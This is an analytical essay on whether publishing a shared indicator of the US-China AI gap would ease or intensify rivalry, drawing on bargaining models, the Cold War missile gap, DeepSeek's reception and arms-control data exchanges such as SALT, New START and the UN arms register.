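Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state expects 70 from war and the weaker one 10, so any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting. But if the weaker state thinks the odds are even, it expects 40 from war and will refuse anything less. The stronger state cannot fix this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak state would make the same announcement.

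This is the best theoretical argument for a shared indicator that neither government controls. If both governments believed its figure, it could close the gap between 80% and 50% that their own statements could not. The analogy is limited because a lead in AI models does not translate neatly into the odds of winning a war, and no test of a model measures a government's resolve.

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both sides today fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. Better information does not solve this. If a trusted and accurate indicator showed that China would overtake the United States within a year, American leaders would have a new reason to act early, since China could reopen any bargain once it was ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes to the period before one state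 develops artificial superintelligence and treats commitment as the greater danger.

Collecting the information can also be a threat in itself. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that might arm and another that wants to check whether it has. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to win the arms race. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than the arming state can safely reveal, no deal is possible. If monitoring carried no such risk, their model would always allow a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state could open up until cheating was bound to be noticed.

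Dual-use technology makes the conflict worse. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit aircraft, because telling civil from military production would have required inspections that exposed military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and AI has many of both. Large data centres, like the warships, are hard to hide. An unreleased model is more like the aircraft, because a foreign tester with full access might learn how it was trained or how to attack it.

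A shared indicator needs less openness than an arms agreement because there is no promise to verify, but it does not raise the amount of openness each side can accept. The conflict between openness and security almost disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can test. For closed models, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a possible example. American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A test that released only a model's score would do something similar. Coe and Vaynman also suggest third-party monitors, but these work only if both sides think them impartial and secure. Chinese officials could point to Iraq, where American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections.

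### A noisy ranking that everyone reads

Even an honest, publicly reported number can have too much influence. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act correctly given the facts while also staying close to what everyone else does. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. Because the public signal is the best guide to what others will do, people rationally give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

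The amount of extra weight follows from a formula. Let α be the precision of the public signal y and β that of the private signal x, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight people put on matching others. Each person then acts on

(αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r)).

With r at 0, this is the ordinary best estimate of the truth. As r rises, the private signal counts for less.

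Suppose a monthly ranking puts China two months behind the United States, while an American official's staff estimate the gap at eight months. If the two are equally precise, the best estimate is five months. But suppose the official also wants to stay in step with Congress, the press and other agencies, and r, the weight on doing so, is 0.8. The official will then rationally act as if the gap were three months, while still believing that five is the best estimate.

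Overreaction does not by itself make the ranking harmful. With r at 0.8, the formulas imply that publishing it is better than publishing nothing if its precision is at least 60% of the private estimates'. If the private estimates are typically off by three months, the ranking can be off by up to about 3.9. A monthly ranking with a typical error of six months would fail that test, but averaging it over three months would reduce the error to about 3.5 months, enough to pass, if the monthly errors were independent. Australia similarly moved its trade figures from monthly to quarterly publication because the noise was making financial markets too volatile. An AI ranking that reports each new model as a change in national standing has the same problem. However, its errors may persist from month to month, and averaging would then help less.

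Other economists dispute how often the harm occurs. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model favours transparency. The formulas partly support him, since improving an already published signal does harm only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones. Hellwig found that announcements always improve welfare in a model of firms that set prices. The finding that people overweight public information is more robust. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, also found that when people want to match one another, they become more sensitive to public information and the total outcome becomes more volatile.

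This model fits the crowd of officials, investors and journalists inside each country better than it fits the two governments. If one government speeds up whenever it expects the other to, the same logic applies between them. But if a laggard gives up when it expects the leader to speed up, their actions are substitutes. Morris and Shin show that players then give too much weight to their private information, so a public ranking would have too little influence on them.

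### When publishing a gap calms or inflames

In a two-team race with enmity at 0.5, µ at 1 and the leader's capability at 1.0, publication lowers the chance of disaster only when the laggard trails by more than a third of the leader's capability. Before publication, the leader knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level of 0.67, so the chance of disaster is 33%. If the leader then learns that the laggard is at 0.9, the chance rises to 80%. If it learns that the laggard is at 0.6, the chance falls to 20%. With enmity at 1, the laggard would have to trail by more than half for publication to lower the risk.

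Publishing the gap only in months when it is wide would not work for long, because readers would soon treat silence as a sign that it is narrow. The publisher therefore has to decide whether to publish regularly, whatever the figures show. Averaged over all possible races with an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, regular publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, even though it makes the closest races much riskier.

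A wide gap may not be reassuring when rivals are extremely hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to control it. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

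So publication is most likely to calm the race early on, while luck still matters, if the gap is wider than the rivals feared and each could live with the other's success. It is most likely to inflame the race when both sides expect the next step to be decisive and a precise figure replaces a vague belief in a comfortable lead with proof of a near tie. Governments can change some of these conditions. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether such rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap, so they would need some estimate of it to know whether the pact was worth proposing.

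## Past and present errors in judging a rival's strength

Formal models usually assume that rivals either know the gap between them exactly or do not know it at all. Governments are often worse off than that because they trust a figure that is wrong. Nobody has a reliable count of how often this happens, since historians write more about failed estimates than about accurate ones. One failure is unusually well documented because the CIA later declassified its papers. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles, although the United States was about to take the lead. Better figures corrected the belief in 1961, but both countries went on building missiles.

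### How the missile gap arose

American intelligence agencies at first made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet Union. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) describes how they missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first tests of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. In August 1957 Moscow announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December American analysts were writing that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort.

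The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the agency. The American defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

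Analysts had few facts with which to check the Soviet boast. Their best evidence was that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts reasoned that a country that keeps testing a missile means to deploy it. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but still thought that as many as 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

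The national estimate of February 1960 put current Soviet strength at about ten launchers, not far from the true number that summer, which was four. The forecast was much less accurate. The agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but there were still only four.

The forecast also depended on what analysts were trying to measure. In January 1960 a new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the measure had changed. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, replied that his analysts also had more evidence, but the senators remained sceptical. Redefining an indicator can improve it and still make people trust it less, particularly if the new figure happens to suit the government.

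Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview for the CIA, write that the armed services expected the projections to affect their share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The Air Force also kept its own list of suspected launch sites. When it finally shared the list in 1960, an interagency working group assessed about 95 locations and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range.

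Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of about 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of anything on that scale. The Air Force replied that the spy planes had not yet looked in the right places, and nobody could prove it wrong because the planes had covered only part of the country. On 1 May 1960, Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 and the flights ended. The next national estimate, in August, carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

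### How satellites closed it

That same month the first fully successful CORONA spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. Analysts could then check the suspected ICBM sites one by one, and they found that most were either not ICBM sites or in an early stage of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

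On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their figure for current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. According to the estimate, the force was probably small because the SS-6 was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and develop a smaller missile instead. The SS-6's tests were a poor indicator of how many would become weapons, partly because it remained the main rocket of the Soviet space programme.

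The table shows how the forecasts for mid-1963 changed. The Soviet Union actually had 91 ICBM launchers by then.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 |

The photographs brought every agency closer to the truth, but the Air Force still expected more than twice as many launchers as there turned out to be. Satellites also revealed a threat to Western Europe that a ranking by ICBMs alone would have missed. The September estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

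### Telling the public, and Moscow

The public correction came in stages. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary at the time, told WGBH many years later that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. When Defence Secretary Robert McNamara first told reporters this, the White House was very embarrassed, because John F. Kennedy had made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign.

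Gilpatric's dates are surprisingly early, because in June 1961 the main intelligence estimate still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers. But he was comparing the two countries' whole nuclear forces, including the size and reliability of their weapons. On that basis, the United States could have been ahead whichever launcher count was right.

Officials also had political reasons for saying America was strong. A memorandum published by the Office of the Historian advised the administration to avoid any implication that the United States was weaker, "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal". The announcement turned out to be accurate, but a foreign government that knew of this advice would have had good reason to doubt it.

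Four days after the September estimate, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, leaked its main finding. On 21 October, Gilpatric gave a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, as Time's *Our Real Strength* noted at the time. Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe "the Kremlin boasts", as quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*. In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he linked the speech to the Berlin crisis and to discussions with NATO allies.

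According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the administration also showed photographs to its NATO allies in briefings that Soviet spies were almost certain to hear about. Two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister told a party congress in Moscow, "The threat does not frighten us!"

The speech showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew how few missiles he had, and the NATO briefings made it clear that they wanted him to know they knew. Before the autumn of 1961 only the Soviets had the correct figure, and afterwards it was close to common knowledge. That ended the bluff, although the two governments never agreed on a number or discussed one.

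### What the correction changed

The mistaken belief had already affected American policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird write that the corrected estimate gave the government a basis for rationalising its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, but they name no programme that it cancelled as a result. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. It might have built more if it had still believed in the gap, but we can't test this.

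Soviet leaders were also unwilling to remain behind. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of the United States, and historians usually count his shortage of ICBMs among his motives. In March 1963 American intelligence judged, in an estimate published by the Office of the Historian, that the Soviets were "far from willing" to accept strategic inferiority. According to a CIA document posted by The Black Vault, the Soviets had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972.

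The accurate figure ended a false fear in the United States but gave the Soviet Union a well-founded one. This is one case, and the two countries disagreed about much more than missiles, so it would be wrong to blame the whole Soviet build-up on Gilpatric's speech. Still, the case is evidence against the hope that correcting a misperception will by itself slow a race.

Even with good photographs, American analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to explain why the Soviet force was growing as it did, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. Many thought Moscow wanted supremacy, but the board responsible for national estimates doubted that this was a realistic goal.

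On a tape described in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy jokingly calls himself "a patriotic and misguided man" for helping to spread the myth of the missile gap, and asks for someone to study how it arose.

### What Americans believed about AI in 2018

Survey evidence suggests that the public can misjudge a technological rival too. In June 2018 the Governance of AI Program at Oxford (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 American adults. Each respondent rated only one country, the United States or China, against other industrialised countries in AI research and development. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46% rated the United States above average, including 10% who called its AI the best in the world. For China the total was 52%, including 7% who called its AI the best.

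GovAI considered both ratings too low, because the two countries led the world on almost any measure of total achievement. The respondents also gave China a slight edge that the available figures did not support. In 2017, for example, 34% of the presenters at a leading AI conference were American and 23% were Chinese.

GovAI also cited an estimate by Jeffrey Ding, another Oxford researcher, that China had about half the AI capability of the United States. Ding's figure came from an index that combined several kinds of evidence, so different weights would have changed it. Even so, it was far from the rough parity that the respondents seemed to see. GovAI suggested that news stories about China catching up might explain their answers, but the survey did not test this.

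In a separate experiment, GovAI tested whether short news articles could change people's views on an arms race. An article that warned of catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. An article urging America to stay ahead of China and one appealing to common humanity each made little difference.

None of the articles told readers how large the gap between the two countries was. GovAI recommended that later researchers study how factual, unexaggerated information about the two countries' AI affects public opinion. Such research would not show how officials react, since they have their own advisers and classified reports. No published study appears to have tested whether an AI indicator changed a government's decision. Such a test would be difficult because governments seldom reveal which figure influenced a decision,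 and the news that moves an indicator usually reaches officials in other ways too.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

The reaction to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 shows how people can misread a published figure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 as an open-weight model and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. A week later, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million, and they wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

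The $5.6 million cost figure was genuine, but it covered much less than many readers assumed. It came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which the company built R1. DeepSeek had multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, as the report stated, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That estimate is much less certain than DeepSeek's figure, but it is a better guide to what a competitor would have had to spend.

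The claim of parity held up better. OpenAI had first shown o1 in September 2024, and by December it had announced a stronger successor, o3. R1 therefore matched a model that Americans could already use, but not the best one OpenAI had built. The gap between public models was narrowing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that performance differences between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

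American officials misjudged Soviet strength in the 1950s because they had no reliable count of Soviet missiles. DeepSeek published its number with a warning about what it excluded, and many people still drew the wrong conclusion within days. Anyone who publishes a shared indicator should expect headlines to omit the definition, and should probably publish both the figure people will assume they are reading and the narrower one that is easier to measure.

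### Is China racing at all?

In March 2025, two months after R1 appeared, OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Within the previous year, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as the best people. Those who think China is racing can also cite the Chinese government's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

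In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that there is a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to get there first, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They also take Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that it has not consistently raced.

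These claims conflict less than they seem to. A government can want to lead in AI products, research and chips by 2030 without trying to build superintelligence, so a target for such leadership is weak evidence that it is trying to. The evidence for restraint is also limited. Rendall and colleagues say they are judging only China's public conduct, and a secret programme would leave few public signs.

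As with the missile estimates, many of the people making these claims have something to gain, though that doesn't make the claims false. OpenAI's warning came in a submission on American AI policy, and Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the idea of a race to resist regulation. Chinese scholars have their own reasons to reject the idea. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that talk of a race makes officials interpret even defensive measures as hostile. That may well be true, but it would also suit the Chinese government for Americans to believe it.

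Rendall and colleagues think China could come to feel it has to race if enough people in the United States insist that it is already racing. If they are right, misjudging China's motives could cause more harm than misjudging the capability gap by several months. They also point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise.

Inlow's method from 1960 might still help. He asked what a large missile programme would need, then looked for it. An all-out Chinese AI effort would need huge data centres and large amounts of electricity and advanced chips, all of which are easier to see than a government's intentions. If outside observers found these on a large scale, the case that China is racing would be much stronger. If they found little, the result would be ambiguous, because American export controls could be holding China back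 from a race it wants to run.

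## Data exchanges and arms registers between military rivals

Khrushchev's bluff ended in 1961 without the American and Soviet governments comparing figures. They began doing so in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969, and took ten years to agree on a list of each other's weapons. Military rivals have since set up several more such systems. These systems show who can produce figures that an enemy will use, and why governments stop supplying them.

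### American figures for both sides

In the first SALT talks, the Soviet delegation gave no numbers for its own forces. The Americans gave estimates for both countries, based largely on satellite photographs, and the Soviets used Western names such as "SS-9" for their own missiles. According to a much-repeated story, a Soviet general asked an American delegate to stop describing Soviet weapons in front of civilians in the Soviet delegation, who weren't supposed to know about them.

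Relying on American counts of Soviet missile silos worked better than one might expect. Silos take a long time to dig and cannot move, so the Americans could count them well, and Soviet officials could compare the count with the true number without revealing it. They had good reason to object if the count was too high, but none if it was too low. The first agreement limiting these missiles, in 1972, barred new silos, so the negotiators did not have to write down how many already existed.

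The second treaty, SALT II, set ceilings on several kinds of weapon, which required an agreed starting point. Each country declared its forces on 18 June 1979, the day they signed the treaty. The copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1979) lists 1,054 American launchers for ICBMs, the land-based missiles at issue in the missile gap. Of these, 550 held missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target.

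| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of these, with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of these, with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The treaty's overall ceiling was due to fall to 2,250. By declaring 2,504, Moscow accepted that it would have to scrap 254 launchers or bombers, and Washington 33. The chief Soviet negotiator reportedly told the Americans that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. The two countries were to update the list at each regular session of their joint commission, according to Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*. Neither could send inspectors, so each checked the other with its own satellites and listening posts, which treaties call "national technical means".

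The US Senate never approved SALT II, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway, but President Reagan ended the US commitment in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists three of his complaints: the Soviets had too many launchers and bombers, had deployed a second new type of ICBM, and were encrypting the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

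The dispute over the new missile is the most relevant to AI. The treaty allowed each country one new type of ICBM. Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type, while Moscow said it was an improved SS-13, an older missile. An agreed count of launchers could not settle this, because the two sides disagreed about how much a missile could change before it became a new type. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Reagan said that American forces would in future depend on the Soviet threat and not on SALT standards.

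### Fifteen years without a troop count

Troops were much harder to agree on than missiles. In October 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes delegates from 12 NATO countries and seven Pact countries still meeting every week after seven years.

NATO wanted each alliance to come down to 700,000 ground troops. In 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000 in the area, but NATO estimated 962,000. The Pact would have to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count and about 262,000 by NATO's, so accepting the other side's figure meant accepting its position on the cuts. At the end of that year the Pact still had a lead of more than 150,000 men, according to NATO statistics reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*, but the two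 alliances were roughly level by the Pact's own figures.

Satellites could photograph barracks but not count the people inside, so Western analysts estimated the Pact's forces from its number of divisions and the men and tanks each probably held. A wrong assumption about a typical division threw off the whole total. In 1974, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500 because they now believed that nearly all divisions were receiving extra tanks, not just some as they had assumed (CIA, 1974). The two alliances also disagreed about whom to count, since some men in Eastern uniforms did jobs that civilians did in the West.

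The NATO governments had to agree among themselves on an estimate of Warsaw Pact manpower for the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls this estimate the principal "currency" of the talks, because the negotiators expected to set the reductions in numbers of troops. Outsiders could check very little of this, since NATO showed its 1976 figures to the conference but did not publish them. Hansard records that when a member of the British parliament asked in 1978 how many tanks each side had added, the defence secretary replied that it was not usual to publish NATO's strength, then estimated that the Pact had added about 1,000.

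Bad data and the Eastern side's aims both hindered the talks. Bluth, working from newly opened archives, found that the Eastern side was trying to preserve its military advantages and constrain West Germany's forces. A government with those aims benefits from a long argument about counting. The talks ended in early 1989 without an agreement.

By then the Soviet position on data had changed. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that they had to report truthfully because the enemy already knew the real figures, to within tens of thousands of men and thousands of tanks. If the Pact published anything else, he argued, its opponents could accuse it of lying to the whole world. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records his remarks. The ability of Western intelligence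 to expose false figures was a more dependable reason for honesty than goodwill.

NATO published an assessment of both alliances' forces in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact published its own in January 1989. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a private research institute in London, already had a third set of figures, which the Los Angeles Times quoted in *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

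| Publisher | NATO troops | Pact troops | NATO tanks | Pact tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IISS, 1988–89 | 2.34 million | 2.14 million | 22,200 | 53,000 |
| NATO, November 1988 | 2.21 million | 3.09 million | 16,400 | 51,500 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 3.66 million | 3.57 million | 30,700 | 59,500 |

NATO and the Warsaw Pact gave very different counts of their forces. The Pact credited NATO with nearly twice as many tanks as NATO reported, and with about 1.4 million more troops, partly because the Pact counted sailors. The Pact also reported about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO thought it had, because it included light tanks. Much of the discrepancy therefore came from differing definitions rather than lying.

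American officials nevertheless called the Eastern figures "in the right ballpark" and thought they might help new talks about to open in Vienna, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. Those talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in under two years. The negotiators started with tanks, artillery and aircraft instead of people, and agreed on detailed data exchanges and inspections. That made counting easier, but it mattered more that the Soviet leadership now wanted an agreement. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had said in January that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported.

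### New START, and what is left of it

The most thorough exchange between nuclear rivals was New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own 800 launchers and bombers in all. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, citing the State Department, lists 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges every six months and advance notice of missile launches among the checks. Between exchanges, each country notified the other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repair, and the two sent more than 25,000 notifications in total.

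The treaty's inspections covered what satellites could not see, such as whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. An inspector would choose a missile, the hosts would open its nose, and the inspector would count the covered objects inside without learning how they were built. The inspector could then compare the count with the number the hosts had declared.

The agreed number was partly a convention, because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs and cruise missiles it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. Both governments knew that the rule understated their bomber weapons, but they used it because counting weapons in storage would have been harder. An agreed figure can be useful for comparison over time even if nobody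 thinks it is the true total.

The public saw only totals, which the State Department published twice a year. In September 2022, the last time it published figures for both countries, the United States had 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,549, one below the limit.

The pandemic stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and test-flight information, and the United States then largely did the same. That May the United States published its warhead and launcher totals again and invited Russia to publish its own, but Russia did not.

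After the suspension, Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries still had their satellites, and on that evidence American officials concluded that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits. But the State Department's 2024 report, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of that year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Before 2020, inspectors could have helped settle whether it had.

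New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, and Trump had called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. That conditional promise is all that remains, and each side can check the other's compliance only from a distance. The treaty had also barred the two countries from interfering with each other's satellites. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* points out that without this ban, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack when a warning satellite stops working.

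A data exchange between governments depends on the rest of their relationship, and these exchanges broke down without anyone finding the data to be false. Russia left over Ukraine. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", meaning that it left out China (RFE/RL, 2026). Similarly, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

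China has never joined a nuclear data exchange with Washington. Its officials say that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, so those two countries should cut theirs first. A smaller power may also be safer if its rival isn't sure how many weapons it has or where they are. China does, however, exchange figures on troops and equipment near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian states, and accepts inspections there, under a 1997 agreement with those countries. Those figures are confidential, which suggests that China is more willing to share military data with its neighbours than to publish it.

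Nuclear openness has declined elsewhere too. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

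### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

An alternative is to publish figures for everyone. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had fought with a huge stock of imported weapons, the UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms. Each year every government may report how many major weapons it exported and imported, in seven categories:

- battle tanks;
- armoured combat vehicles;
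- large-calibre artillery;
- combat aircraft, including armed drones;
- attack helicopters;
- warships;
- missiles and missile launchers.

Governments can also report their own weapons stocks, purchases from domestic factories, and small arms. Reporting is voluntary, and the UN publishes the reports without checking them. The 2025 edition of the register (United Nations, 2025) has 157 pages, mostly tables from governments.

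Both the seller and the buyer can report a sale to the Register, so readers can compare their entries. If France reports sending ten aircraft to India and India reports receiving eight, readers know that something needs explaining. If India reports nothing, readers still learn about the sale from the French entry. The two entries often differ for innocent reasons, for example because one government records the contract and the other the delivery.

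Participation peaked in the early 2000s, when more than 120 governments reported each year. In 2016 a United Nations expert group expressed serious concern about the decline since 2008. The United Nations (2024) put the share of member states reporting at 37%, compared with 33% for its separate report on military spending. Slides from an Arms Trade Treaty meeting in August 2026 appear to show 65 returns for 2021, 79 for 2022, 72 for 2023 and 76 for 2024. On those figures, participation has stopped declining, at a little over half its peak.

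The fall in the total number of reports overstates how much information is missing. The experts noted that "nil" returns, in which a government reports that it bought and sold nothing, fell along with the total. Readers lose very little when a nil return is missing, and most of the largest exporters still report. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* attributes part of the problem to governments that lack the staff or procedures to collect the data. A legal duty to report doesn't seem to solve it. Members of the separate Arms Trade Treaty must file annual reports, but Control Arms (2026), which campaigns for the treaty, found that only 68% of them had done so for 2024.

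UNIDIR also discusses a complaint that the Register is unfair. A country's imported tanks appear in it, but a country that builds its own tanks need not declare them. Importers can reasonably feel that they are expected to be more open than the big arms producers.

China reported to the UN Register in its first years but stopped in 1998 because the United States had begun listing its arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as a Chinese province and the sales as illegal, and it saw listing them in a UN document as treating Taiwan like a state. China resumed reporting in 2007, explaining that the United States had stopped listing the sales.

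For about nine years, China submitted no returns to the UN Register of Conventional Arms because the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan in its own. Nobody disputed how many weapons had been sold, since Washington announced the sales at home. China resumed reporting after the United States dropped the sales from its returns, so readers of the Register today have to look elsewhere for them.

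The Register is also slow to change. The same 2016 group recommended naming armed drones in the aircraft category, about 15 years after the United States first fired missiles from one in combat.

### SIPRI's estimates from outside

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish government founded in 1966, compiles its own database of arms transfers without waiting for governments to report them. Its staff draw on newspapers, specialist magazines, company statements and official documents, including governments' returns to the Register. The database covers deliveries of major weapons since 1950, including American sales to Taiwan, and anyone can search it.

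Such deliveries are hard to add up because a frigate and a missile are so different. Prices work poorly as a common unit because governments often keep them secret, discount them for allies or bundle in training and spare parts. SIPRI therefore invented the trend-indicator value (TIV), which measures the military resources transferred, whatever the buyer paid. SIPRI starts with weapons whose production cost is known, then values similar weapons by comparing features such as size, performance, electronics and age. A used weapon gets 40% of the value of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has substantially modernised it.

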